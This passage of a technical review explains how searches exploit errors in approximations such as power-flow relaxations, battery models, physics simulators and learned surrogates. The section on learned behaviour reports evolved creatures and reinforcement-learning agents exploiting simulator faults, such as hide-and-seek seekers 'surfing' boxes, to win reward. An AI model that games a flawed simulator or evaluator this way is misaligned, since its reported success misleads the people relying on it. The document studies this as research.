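where j runs over the neighbouring buses. The first sum comes from the bus's own voltage and forms the diagonal of the matrix that describes the network. The second comes from the neighbours' voltages and has the opposite sign. The two cancel, provided no equipment connects the bus to the ground. The printed argument omits the diagonal term and counts the others as positive, and the leftover looks like a contradiction. In the two-bus grid this leftover would be 0.99, almost as much as the entire load, although the loss is only 0.01.

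The two-bus grid is also a counterexample to the broad claim. Adding an estimated loss of 0.01 to the DC dispatch gives 1.01, which is AC feasible because it lies between 1.0093 and 1.0111. In a larger grid, a corrected dispatch can still break voltage or line limits, but the total-loss argument does not imply that it must.

### How operators repair a dispatch

After the market clears, operators run an AC calculation with the generators' active outputs set to the market's values. One of them, the slack generator, can deviate from its value so that total generation equals demand plus losses. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that with a plain DC dispatch this generator has to cover all the losses, and that large overloads systematically appear on the lines next to it. When the calculation finds no workable state, operators manually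 override some of the market's decisions, which typically raises costs.

*Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* lists other repairs, including moving power between neighbouring areas, switching lines and adjusting transformers. Operators may also run the DC problem again with tighter limits. This rules out some cheaper plans but makes the chosen one more likely to work, which is the same trade-off as shrinking the square inside the arm's reach.

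### Relaxations that let power disappear

Researchers have also studied convex relaxations of the AC problem, which keep losses and reactive power in the model but loosen the non-convex equations. Let ℓ stand for the square of the current in a line, so that the line loses rℓ. If active power P and reactive power Q enter the line at voltage v, physics requires

ℓ = (P² + Q²)/v²

The second-order cone (SOC) relaxation replaces the equals sign with ≥, so a line in the relaxed problem can lose more power than its current would cause, but not less. When electricity is expensive, these extra losses would raise the cost of the solution, so the relaxation is often exact.

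If the generator in the two-bus grid cannot run below 1.05, no AC state is feasible, because the load and the largest possible loss add up to only 1.0111. The relaxation still has a feasible solution, with ℓ = 5 and a loss of 0.05. Its voltages are 1.03 and 0.995, well within their limits, and the generator also supplies 0.5 of reactive power. The power entering the line would give an ℓ of only about 1.3, so most of the loss has no physical cause.

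Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and Molzahn (2019), in *Inexact Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow*, examined two other relaxations, one of them the quadratic convex relaxation (QC), on up to 96 test grids with 14 to 3,120 buses. In several cases, the relaxed cost was within 1% of the best known AC cost but the solution was far from AC feasible. They point out that even a gap of zero does not guarantee AC feasibility. The robot arm shows how this can happen, since the unreachable corner (1, 1) has the correct value for x.

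Penalties that steer a relaxation towards AC-feasible points helped only sometimes. In tests on 45 grids, Venzke and colleagues found that these methods failed in about a third of the cases, and that the feasible solutions were up to 47.7% worse than the reference. Using the relaxed solution as the starting point for an AC solver was more useful, and saved time in over 75% of cases with the best-performing solver. The final answer comes from the AC equations, so an error in the relaxation mainly affects the search.

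### What it costs to restore feasibility

Operators repair plans in different ways, so the cost of a repair depends as much on the method they choose as on the original plan. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, therefore estimate the smallest repair that would work. They first look for the fewest generators whose active output has to change, then for the lowest cost with that many changes.

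Testing every combination of generators would take too long on a large grid, so the method first ranks the generators. It solves the AC problem with an added penalty λ Σₖ |Pₖ − Pₖ,plan|, where Pₖ is the output of generator k and Pₖ,plan is its output in the approximate plan. It starts with a very large λ, halves it repeatedly and ranks the generators by the order in which they move away from the plan. It then frees the first m generators, fixes the others at their planned outputs and solves the AC problem without the penalty. The problem always has a solution because it allows some demand to go unserved at a very high price. The smallest m at which all demand is served gives the estimated repair.

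Johnson and Shin applied the method to the public test grids of the PGLib-OPF library under typical operating conditions, leaving out cases where a solver did not converge. They compared four kinds of plan. One came from the AC equations themselves, solved to a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. The averages were:

| Plan | Relation to the AC problem | Capacity of generators to adjust | Cost increase |
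|---|---|---|---|
| DC | approximation | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| SOC | relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| QC | relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Loose-tolerance AC | same equations, less precise solution | 6.1% | 0.42% |

The cost increases are relative to the AC solution at the tight tolerance. The capacity figures include the full capacity of every generator in the adjustable group, however little its output changes, so 15.6% is not the share of electricity that has to come from somewhere else. The relaxations needed slightly larger repairs than the DC plan but ended at a lower cost. Johnson and Shin suggest that including losses and reactive power brings a plan closer to the AC optimum in cost, even if more generators have to change their output.

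The results varied by grid. On one with 6,515 buses, the loose-tolerance plan needed 28 adjustable generators and cost 0.38% more. The DC plan and both relaxations each needed 152, and cost 1.95% more for DC and 1.18% more for each relaxation. The method tries at most 101 group sizes per grid, so all three may have landed on 152 because the sizes tried are widely spaced. Every type of plan also had some cases with no increase in cost.

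Johnson and Shin describe their results as a lower bound on the cost of the repairs operators actually make. They let reactive power and voltages adjust freely, which makes the repair look cheaper than it would for an operator with less freedom. But the estimate can also be too high, because the ranking may not be the best one and the solver finds only local optima. They also assume that operators stop adjusting once the dispatch is feasible. Their DC model includes no estimate of losses, although many operators use one, so the 1.10% may overstate the benefit of replacing an actual market model. They did not test neural networks that predict the dispatch.

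The case for simplifying has weakened as computers have improved. Johnson and Shin cite an AC problem with 78,484 buses that took about 16 seconds to solve on a graphics processor and about 390 seconds on a conventional one. The set of running power stations was fixed in that problem. Choosing which stations to switch on while also satisfying the AC equations remains an open problem.

### A battery that charges and discharges at once

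A grid battery offers a smaller case, in which the missing condition fits on one line. Let c be the power it draws while charging and d the power it delivers while discharging. With an efficiency of 90% each way, the stored energy E changes over a period of length Δ by

E_new = E_old + Δ(0.9c − d/0.9)

Suppose the battery is full and the price of electricity is −20 per MWh, so the market pays people to consume. Charging at 10 MW adds 9 MWh in an hour, and discharging at 8.1 MW removes 8.1/0.9 = 9 MWh. If the battery does both at once, its stored energy stays the same, within the capacity limit. It draws 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 MW from the grid, turns it into heat and earns 38 an hour.

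An ordinary battery cannot charge and discharge at the same moment. The condition that prevents it is

c × d = 0

Mathematicians call this either-or condition a complementarity condition. (Contact between two hard objects obeys a similar one, since either the gap or the force between them is zero, and many robot simulators relax it.) The allowed pairs (c, d) lie on two axes, so the feasible set is not convex. Modellers can enforce the condition with a binary variable for each period, equal to 1 for charging and 0 for discharging, but solving time can grow quickly with the number of these variables. They often drop the condition instead, which leaves a linear problem.

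### When dropping the condition does no harm

At a price of +20 per MWh, the same trick would cost 38 an hour, so an optimiser would avoid it. Prat, Lusby and Pinson (2025), in *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation of the Energy Storage*, prove that the relaxation is exact if prices never fall below zero or if the battery has no losses. The relaxation may still have other optimal solutions in which the battery charges and discharges at the same time. For one day in 2023 when the price was zero for a single hour, they found two schedules that each made a profit of €131.76, one of which charged and discharged the battery simultaneously in that hour.

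When the price is negative, the relaxed problem lets a lossy battery earn money by charging and discharging at the same time. Delivering one extra unit of energy while keeping the store unchanged requires 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 extra units of charging, so the battery is paid to consume the extra 0.23 units. The relaxed schedule will include this whenever the charger has spare capacity, which it does not have if the battery is already filling at its maximum rate. Prat and colleagues prove that in any hour with a negative price, every optimal relaxed schedule charges and discharges together unless the battery's energy is rising or falling at the fastest possible rate.

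The length of a run of negative prices therefore matters. On 25 March 2023, prices in the Danish zone DK1 were negative for four hours in a row. An empty 1 MWh battery with 90% efficiency each way can charge at full power throughout those hours only if its charger is rated at no more than 1/(4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.278 MW. The relaxed schedule satisfied the either-or condition with a 0.27 MW charger but violated it very slightly with a 0.28 MW charger.

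When there are several runs of negative prices, the relaxation is exact if the battery can discharge enough before each run to charge at full power throughout it. The longest run in DK1 that year lasted 32 hours, which lowers the limit for a 1 MWh battery to about 0.035 MW. Apart from a rare exception, any battery that can fill in less than 32 hours would break the condition in a relaxed schedule covering that run. Prat and colleagues assume that the battery is too small to affect prices and may finish with any amount of energy. Requiring a specific final level can make the problem more frequent.

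They also show that binary variables are necessary only in hours with negative prices, which removes most of them in a typical year without changing the maximum profit. Another option is to add a restriction, such as forbidding discharge whenever the price is negative. This keeps the problem linear and prevents simultaneous charging and discharging in those hours, but it can also exclude the best schedule a real battery could follow. When Prat and colleagues changed one price in the middle of the 32-hour run to almost zero, the best plan for one battery was to charge for 31 hours and discharge for one.

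### Alternating within the hour

A schedule in which a battery charges and discharges in the same hour might be realistic, because the battery could do one after the other. In *Tight MIP Formulations for Optimal Operation and Investment of Storage Including Reserves*, Elgersma, Morales-España and colleagues (2024) accept that some fast devices could do this, as could groups of batteries in which some charge while others discharge. They argue that a unit that is already full could not, but a full battery could discharge first to make room.

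The battery's power rating is a firmer limit. Suppose it can charge or discharge at no more than 10 MW. Starting full, it could deliver about 4.5 MWh in the first 27 minutes and take in about 5.5 MWh in the remaining 33, ending full again. It would consume a net 1.05 MWh and earn 21 rather than 38. To average 10 MW of charging and 8.1 MW of discharging over the same hour, it would need a rating of at least 18.1 MW. The relaxed schedule therefore overstates the profit, although part of that profit is achievable.

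Alternating between charging and discharging also requires the rest of the grid to absorb the swings, which a small system may be unable to do. Elgersma and colleagues studied a system with two generators and one storage unit, in which demand rises from 10 MW in the first hour to 36 MW in the second. The cheap generator can raise its output by at most 15 MW an hour. In the relaxed plan, the storage unit charges at 5.8 MW and discharges at 2.0 MW during the first hour. This wastes energy, which lets the cheap generator start at 13.8 MW instead of 12.3 MW and reach 28.8 MW in the second hour, so the expensive generator isn't needed. The relaxed plan costs $130.3, compared with $173.2 for the best plan that doesn't charge and discharge at the same time.

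Wasting energy is worthwhile in this example, even though no price is negative, because it gets around the limit on the cheap generator. Alternating between charging and discharging would not make the plan workable, because supply and demand must balance at every moment. Whenever the storage unit discharged, the steady 13.8 MW from the generator would leave a surplus that nothing could absorb.

The same fault can distort decisions about what to build. In a second example, the solution to the relaxed problem did without a $5,000 transmission line by wasting energy in storage, at a total cost of $3,205. With the either-or condition in place, the line was necessary and the total cost was $5,882. A planner who relied on the relaxed solution would leave out a line the system needs.

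Elgersma and colleagues tightened the relaxation with two linear conditions. The energy charged during a period must fit into the space available at its start, and the energy discharged must already be stored by then. They prove that no linear description of a single period can be tighter. In both examples, the two conditions were enough to recover the correct cost.

In a problem with 1,460 periods, the tighter conditions reduced the number of periods with simultaneous charging and discharging from 663 to 363, but still did not eliminate them. The computed cost rose only from $63,053 to $63,094, which closed less than 1% of the gap to the best physically realistic plan, at $70,515. The number of violations was therefore a poor measure of the error in cost. Both relaxations took under a second to solve. With binary variables and the tighter conditions, the solver found the best realistic plan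 in 12.3 seconds.

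## Errors of simulators that search turns into results

A simulator with the right equations can still compute motions that violate them, because its time steps, mesh and approximate treatment of contact introduce errors. An artefact is a feature of the result that comes from the numerical method rather than the physics. Most artefacts are small in everyday use, but a search through thousands of designs can find the few designs with large artefacts.

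### Energy from a time step

Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. Its position x and velocity v obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x, where ω sets how fast it oscillates. Its energy per unit of mass, ½(v² + ω²x²), never changes. The explicit Euler method, the simplest way to compute the motion, holds both rates constant during each step of length h:

x_new = x + hv
v_new = v − hω²x

Twice the new energy is therefore

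v_new² + ω²x_new² = (v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)² = (1 + ω²h²)(v² + ω²x²)

because the terms containing the product xv cancel. Every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², wherever the weight is and however fast it moves. With ω = 1 per second and h = 0.1 s, the factor is 1.01. After 100 steps, the energy is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times too large, although the weight has completed fewer than two oscillations.

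Steps one-tenth as long leave an energy excess of about 10% after the same 10 s, but take ten times as much computing. Faster motion makes the error much worse. If ω is 2 instead of 1, 100 steps of 0.1 s multiply the energy by about 50.

Updating the velocity first, then using the new velocity to move the weight, stops the growth in energy. For a weight released from rest with ω = 1 and h = 0.1, the energy then stays within about 5% of the correct value, however long the simulation runs. Both programs use the same equations and step length, so the false energy comes entirely from the order of the updates.

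### Evolved creatures

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers who ran such algorithms. Several of these results depended on faults in a simulator.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. His simulator first used an Euler method, which was adequate for ordinary movement. When he evolved swimmers, however, some twitched small body parts very quickly and gained enough false energy to move through the water at unrealistic speeds. In the oscillator, the energy error grows with the square of ω, which may explain why fast twitching worked. When Sims evolved jumpers, some knocked two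 corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he fixed these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Over the generations, the bodies shrank to a few cells, and the steps became long enough that the lowest cells could sink into the ground between two steps, before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them out.

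A cell moving down at 1 m/s can sink up to 1 mm into the ground in a 1 ms step and up to 10 mm in a 10 ms step. If the correcting force acts like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can release a hundred times as much energy. In Cheney's simulator, the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for choosing the time step. Tests on large bodies alone could have missed the fault, because the simulator used short steps for them.

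Robert Feldt's attempt to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier failed because some candidates braked so hard that the computed force was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. Since zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, the program gave perfect scores to designs that would have destroyed both.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that search can find these errors, but not how often it does.

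### The laws of contact and how simulators relax them

Robots walk and grasp through contact, and their simulators differ most in how they model it. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out three laws for rigid bodies that touch at a point. In these laws, N is the force pushing the surfaces apart, T is the friction force along the surface, c_N is the speed at which the surfaces separate, and c_T is the velocity at which they slide.

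Under the non-penetration law, or Signorini condition, surfaces in contact can push but not pull (N ≥ 0), cannot move into each other (c_N ≥ 0), and stop pushing as soon as they separate (N × c_N = 0). Like the battery's condition c × d = 0, the last of these requires at least one of the two quantities to be zero. Coulomb's law limits the friction force T to |T| ≤ μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. Under the principle of maximum dissipation, friction on a sliding contact removes as much energy as this limit allows, so T has size μN and points directly against the sliding.

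Together the laws form a non-convex problem that the simulator must solve at every time step, but many simulators solve an easier problem instead. The table is based on the comparison by Le Lidec and colleagues and the list of simulators in Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut (2024), *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation*.

| Contact model | Simulators | Laws relaxed | Typical artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
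| Linear (LCP) | ODE, PhysX, DART | Coulomb friction, maximum dissipation | Sliding objects veer off course |
| Cone (CCP) | MuJoCo, Drake | Non-penetration | Sliding objects hover |
| RaiSim's own | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Sliding objects lose too little energy |
| Full problem (NCP) | Bullet, Dojo | None | Errors if the solver stops too early |

The linear model limits friction separately in two directions, |T_x| ≤ μN and |T_y| ≤ μN. This replaces the disc of allowed forces with the square around it. Suppose a block slides at 2 m/s along x and 1 m/s along y. Real friction reduces the two speeds in the ratio 2:1, so the block slides in a straight line until it stops. In the linear model, the force that removes the most energy is at a corner of the square, where its two components are equal. Both speeds then fall at the same rate, so when the motion along y stops, the block is still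 moving at 1 m/s along x. In a simulation by Le Lidec and colleagues, the linear model pushed a cube off to one side when it should have slid in a straight line.

The cone model keeps the disc but replaces N × c_N = 0 with a condition on the total power at the contact, N × c_N + T · c_T = 0. For a sliding contact, maximum dissipation makes T · c_T equal to −μN|c_T|, so the condition becomes

N × (c_N − μ|c_T|) = 0

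If the surfaces push on each other, they must separate at speed μ|c_T|, which the Signorini condition forbids. The object hovers at a height of about hμ|c_T|, with a contact force acting across the gap. For μ = 0.4 and a sliding speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 0.4 mm with a time step of 1 ms and 4 mm with a time step of 10 ms. The effect disappears when nothing slides. Le Lidec and colleagues note that roboticists still debate whether it matters in practice.

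MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft, which lets objects sink into each other a little and makes the calculation more stable. The softness also acts along the surface, where it turns dry friction into a force that depends on speed. This force is zero when an object is still, so an object on a slope has to creep downhill before friction can hold it. Le Lidec and colleagues find no physical justification for how MuJoCo sets this softness and consider it a numerical trick.

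*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a soft contact calibrated to measurements may describe a rubber fingertip better than a rigid one. But when parts fit tightly, the same softness can let a simulated part slide into place where the real one would jam.

### How large the contact errors are

The energy loss of a cube sliding to a stop has an exact solution. Le Lidec and colleagues compared the models with this solution. The cone model was far off, RaiSim's model was closer but removed too little energy, and only the full problem matched well.

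A simulator that keeps all three laws can still give a poor answer, because its solver may not finish. When Le Lidec and colleagues placed a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the methods that handle one contact at a time reached their iteration limit and produced unrealistic motion, even when solving the full problem.

They then simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot whose controller repeatedly replans its movements as it walks. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed. On slippery ground with μ = 0.3 and bumps of about 10 cm, the speeds under the cone and RaiSim models differed significantly from those under the full problem. The feet slid more there, and both models only approximate sliding contacts. A developer who checked a simulator only on flat ground could therefore misjudge how it performs on rough terrain. The study compared reimplemented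 solvers with one another, not with a real walking robot, so it doesn't show which model is closest to real ground.

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compares three simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Acosta and colleagues adjusted each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to match the recordings as closely as possible. The average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. They consider this surprisingly good for impacts without much bounce, but the simulators generally failed to reproduce the bounce.

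Time steps shorter than 1/1480 s did not improve any of the three simulators, which suggests that the errors came from the contact models rather than the integration. The fitted friction coefficients were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, although a tilt test had given 0.18. The fitted values probably compensated for errors elsewhere. The parameter value that best fits the data is therefore not necessarily the true value of the physical property.

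### Learned behaviour that depends on contact errors

In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error, guided by a reward, to improve its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The reward included no term for using these objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had begun to rearrange the objects for protection, and after another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb over obstacles into the hiders' shelter. Later the seekers used a ramp to get on top of a box and rode, or "surfed", the box to the shelter.

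A person standing on a box cannot glide across a floor with it in this way. When their feet push on the box, the box pushes back equally, so the two together gain no lasting forward motion. The simulation must have supplied a driving force with no equal and opposite reaction. The environment worked well enough for ordinary running, and the fault became useful only when the competition rewarded a new way into the shelter.

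More recent work has found similar behaviour in robot training. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) trained policies to operate simulated objects with joints. Where an object's dynamics were inconsistent, some policies succeeded by repeatedly applying force to counteract the fault. The paper concludes that a policy can complete a task through artefacts of one particular simulator, and that successful training does not show that the object's physics is correct. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, reports that learning systems still break the intended limits of their training environments. Its 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, are also a selection, so they cannot show how often this happens.

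Artefacts can also count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested more than ten robot-control models on simulated tasks and found frequent cases in which the robot put an object in the right place and a simulator error then threw the object out of position. The benchmark recorded these cases as policy failures. The paper's tool detects them by looking for objects that start moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain, then rerunning the episode with one simulation parameter changed. Without this check, a developer who picks the policy with the highest success rate may choose one that avoids the faulty contacts over one that places objects better.

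### Checkerboards in structural design

Simulators of solid structures can make a similar error even when nothing moves. In topology optimisation, a program distributes a limited amount of material so that a part deforms as little as possible under a load. It divides the available area into small squares and gives each a density ρ between 0 (void) and 1 (solid). A common method, SIMP, sets the stiffness of each square to ρ³ times that of solid material. A square of half density then has only one-eighth of the full stiffness, which steers the design towards clear areas of solid and void.

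Without precautions, the optimised part often contains checkerboard patches of alternating solid and void squares. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) attributes them to the artificial stiffness of low-order finite elements. The simulator calculates how the corners of such an element move and uses simple interpolation for the movement inside it.

The size of the error can be worked out from a large checkerboard that is stretched evenly, so that every corner moves in proportion to its position. Two solid squares meet diagonally at each corner. They pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so the forces balance and the even stretch is a valid solution of the computed problem. Each solid square stores as much energy as it would in a solid plate and the void squares store none, so the whole patch has half the energy of a solid plate and therefore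 half the stiffness.

In a real sheet, squares that touch only at their corners have no width to carry a force. The patch would separate, so its stiffness is zero. Low-order elements wrongly give the patch some stiffness because they cannot represent the intense local stretching near a corner.

The same amount of material spread evenly at half density has one-eighth of the full stiffness, so the checkerboard falsely appears four times as stiff. The optimiser therefore fills parts of the design with this pattern, which cannot carry load.

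Using smaller squares does not by itself prevent checkerboards. *HoneyTop90* (2022) optimised a standard test beam with square elements and no filter, and found checkerboards on meshes of both 90 × 30 and 180 × 60 squares. The finer mesh allows a finer checkerboard. With hexagonal elements, the patterns did not appear on either mesh, because neighbouring hexagons always share an edge.

Refining only the deformation calculation does address the cause. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) describes keeping the coarse squares for the design while calculating the deformation on a finer mesh or with higher-order elements. The simulation can then represent more of the stretching near the corners, so the computed stiffness of a checkerboard falls.

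The traditional remedy is a filter, which averages either the densities or the derivatives that guide the search, in each case across neighbouring squares. Suppose a density filter gives a weight of ½ to the square itself and ⅛ to each of the four squares that share an edge with it. In a checkerboard, a solid square becomes ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 0 = ½, and a void square becomes ½ × 0 + 4 × ⅛ × 1 = ½. The pattern becomes an even grey with one-eighth of the full stiffness, so it no longer gives the optimiser any advantage. The 2022 analysis of SIMP proves that checkerboards cannot persist as the mesh becomes finer under suitable regularisation, a family of methods that includes filtering.

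The filter leaves the faulty stiffness calculation unchanged but keeps the search away from designs for which the calculation is badly wrong. However, it also blurs the edges of the part and excludes some fine details that a manufacturer could make.

### Whether better simulators would be enough

It seems reasonable to expect that better simulators will eventually end the problem, since each of these artefacts has an identifiable cause. Sims's creatures moved realistically after he repaired his simulator, and checkerboards have well-understood remedies. Carpentier and colleagues present a contact solver that relaxes none of the three laws and handles both rigid and soft contacts. It simulated a stack of 15 cubes with masses from 1 kg to 10,000 kg, a type of problem on which many earlier methods fail. They report that it is competitive with existing methods on simple problems and better on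 harder ones.

Training a robot policy can take billions of calls to the simulator, according to Le Lidec and colleagues, so a method that is ten times slower may mean ten times less training. Developers have often preferred speed to accuracy. *Physical AI* credits Isaac Gym, which runs the physics and the training on the same graphics processor, with speedups of two to three orders of magnitude, enough to train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes. Le Lidec and colleagues note that Isaac Gym uses an elementary contact model. Faster simulation allows a more thorough search, which also has more chances to find errors in the simpler model. In their 2023 comparison, Le Lidec and colleagues concluded that no existing method was fully satisfactory in accuracy, robustness and speed together.

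Fixing one error in a simulator can also lead the search to exploit another. The fix lowers the score of one impossible design, and the search moves on to the best design that remains, which may be impossible for a different reason. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that William Punch ran with physicists. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, where the physicists' energy model gave a very low value. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next search found another arrangement that scored very well but broke a different physical law.

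Sims's case ended better, even though the simulator was not perfect. Movements that exploited any remaining errors evidently did not score higher than realistic ones, but a new objective could have changed that, just as it can expose a missing constraint.

Even an exact solver works from an idealised description. The three contact laws assume rigid bodies that touch at points, and *Physical AI* notes that adjusting parameters cannot repair a model that leaves out a twisting cable or a soft gripper pad. The scene can also be wrong, particularly now that AI models build some scenes automatically. *Physical AI* cites a test on scans of indoor spaces in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 24 overlapping pairs of furniture, while a specialised program produced none. Even a highly accurate contact solver has to push the objects apart when it starts from such a scene.

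### Randomised simulation

Because no simulator is exact, engineers often train a policy on many versions of one. Domain randomisation samples new simulator parameters for each training run or episode, and the policy has to do well across all of them. A behaviour that works only at one value of friction therefore receives little reward on average. *M3imic* (2026) trained a whole-body robot controller with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 1.6, centre-of-mass shifts of up to 0.1 m, changes in base mass, random pushes of up to 0.5 m/s and sensor noise.

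The method has a good record. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) lists robot control, handling objects with robotic hands and agile walking among the tasks in which policies trained this way worked on real robots without further training. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now transfer routinely, helped by randomisation and learned models of the motors, but that handling objects usually still requires some real data.

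However, the survey *World Models* (2026) warns that randomisation changes parameters within a fixed physics engine whose structural assumptions may be wrong. The hovering in the cone model is an example. At a sliding speed of 1 m/s with steps of 1 ms, the gap is 0.1 mm for μ = 0.1 and 1.6 mm for μ = 1.6. The false force is present across the whole range, so a policy can learn to rely on it even though the friction keeps changing. Varying the time step would change the gap for a given μ, which is why *Physical AI* recommends replaying successful behaviour with smaller steps and tighter solver tolerances.

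Acosta and colleagues add that randomisation works best when the ranges are small and the rest of the dynamics is accurate, and that developers rarely randomise contact parameters other than friction. But a small range can exclude the true value. In one experiment in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), the policy trained on masses from 0.5 to 1.5, around an initial estimate of 1.0, but the true mass was 2.0.

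That paper found it better to measure such parameters first than to randomise widely around a poor guess. But its experiment used a second simulator with the same equations in place of the real world, so measurement could in principle remove all the error. According to the paper, the main errors on real robots come from unmodelled friction, play in the gears, delays and contact, which adjusting masses and lengths cannot correct. It predicts that broad randomisation will be more useful there, but the experiment did not test this.

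Even a very small mismatch between simulator and reality can matter when the task includes a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every training simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet randomisation selects an unsafe policy. For example, the action with the highest reward might lead to a dangerous state 50% of the time in the simulators and 52% of the time in reality, when the limit is 51%. Because the action meets the limit in every simulator, training chooses it over a safe action with a lower reward, whichever mixture of these simulators is used.

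## Optimising through a learned model of the physics

Engineers can often trace a simulator's errors to a time step, a mesh or a simplified law, but a surrogate's errors are harder to trace because they depend on which designs were in the training data. Researchers call it model exploitation when a search finds a design that scores well because of a model error rather than real performance. This happens partly because picking the highest score favours designs that the surrogate overestimates. It also happens partly because the surrogate's errors tend to be largest for designs unlike those in the training data, and physically impossible designs are usually unlike them too.

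### Selection and overestimation

In the formula from *WingBench*, a design's score is its true performance plus an error. Suppose n designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The design with the highest score is then the one with the largest error. On average, its score is too high by 1.54 standard deviations when n is 10, 2.51 when n is 100 and 3.24 when n is 1,000.

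If 1,000 car shapes all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.005, the lowest prediction will be about 0.284, an apparent improvement of 5% that is entirely due to the surrogate's error.

Real designs differ in quality, which makes selection more useful. Suppose true performance is also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. On average, error then makes up a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's apparent lead over the average design. With τ = σ = 1, the winner among 1,000 designs has an apparent lead of 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. Half of this, 2.29, is real, compared with a lead of 3.24 for the truly best design. The search therefore finds a good design but overestimates its performance.

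One objection is that surrogates are smooth, so similar designs have similar errors. Suppose a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to all designs. The common part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which design scores highest, and the average overestimate due to selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 designs, the overestimate falls from 3.24 to 1.02 standard deviations.

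There is also an upper limit that holds for any pattern of correlation. For normal errors and any λ > 0,

exp(λ E[max εᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(λ max εᵢ)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(λεᵢ)] = n exp(λ²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and setting λ = √(2 ln n)/σ gives E[max εᵢ] ≤ σ√(2 ln n). For a million equally good designs, the bound is about 5.3σ. If the typical error σ is 1%, the model overestimates the top-ranked design by at most about 5.3% on average.

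Gradient search can do much worse, even when the errors are smooth. Let the true performance be −½x², which is highest at x = 0, and let the surrogate be −½x² + gx, so its error is the straight line gx. The surrogate is highest at x = g, where it predicts ½g² but the true performance is −½g². When g = 0.5, the mistake is small, since the prediction is 0.125 and the true value is −0.125.

Suppose there are 20 such variables, each with its own slope error of +0.5 or −0.5. The effects add up, so the prediction is 2.5 and the true performance is −2.5. A random draw would rarely have all 20 errors in its favour, but the gradient gives the favourable direction for every variable at once. Correlation between neighbouring designs does not prevent this, because a gradient can follow a smooth error.

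### Why the winner can be physically implausible

This explains overestimation, but an overestimated design can still be physically plausible. The optimiser selects an implausible design only if the model's errors are largest among implausible designs.

For example, suppose an engineer measures the thrown ball's height, 15 + 10t − 5t², only at 0 and 0.5 s and fits the straight line 15 + 7.5t as a surrogate. Between the measurements, the line is within about 0.3 m of the true height. But a search for the greatest height from 0 to 3 s selects t = 3, where the line gives 37.5 m and the ball is on the ground. The surrogate describes a ball that never slows down, which no real throw could produce.

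*HFORD* gives the same explanation for its "optimization illusion", in which circuit designs meet their target only in the surrogate's predictions. According to the paper, these designs arise outside the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. Random samples contain few designs near those limits. If one design in 1,000 is good enough, a random set of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including one. The paper illustrates the mechanism with a sketch of a predicted curve that has the right shape but a misplaced peak, and does not measure how often this happens.

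Impossible designs are also scarce in training data because engineers generally train a surrogate on successful simulations, and a simulator may fail on a shape that makes no physical sense. The surrogate then has no examples showing that such shapes perform badly, but it still predicts their performance.

Neither half of this explanation always holds. A surrogate may remain accurate beyond its training data if the true behaviour is smooth, and may be inaccurate within the range of that data if the behaviour changes sharply. A design unlike those in the data may also be buildable. In some measured cases the optimiser exploited the surrogate's errors, and in others it did not.

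### Cars with drooping rears

The drooping cars in *ShapeBench* come from one of its 103 tasks, which cover eight categories of shape, from wing sections to supersonic aircraft. The car surrogate needs about 0.02 processor-hours per design, compared with about 90 for a flow simulation. Searching thousands of shapes is therefore practical only with the surrogate.

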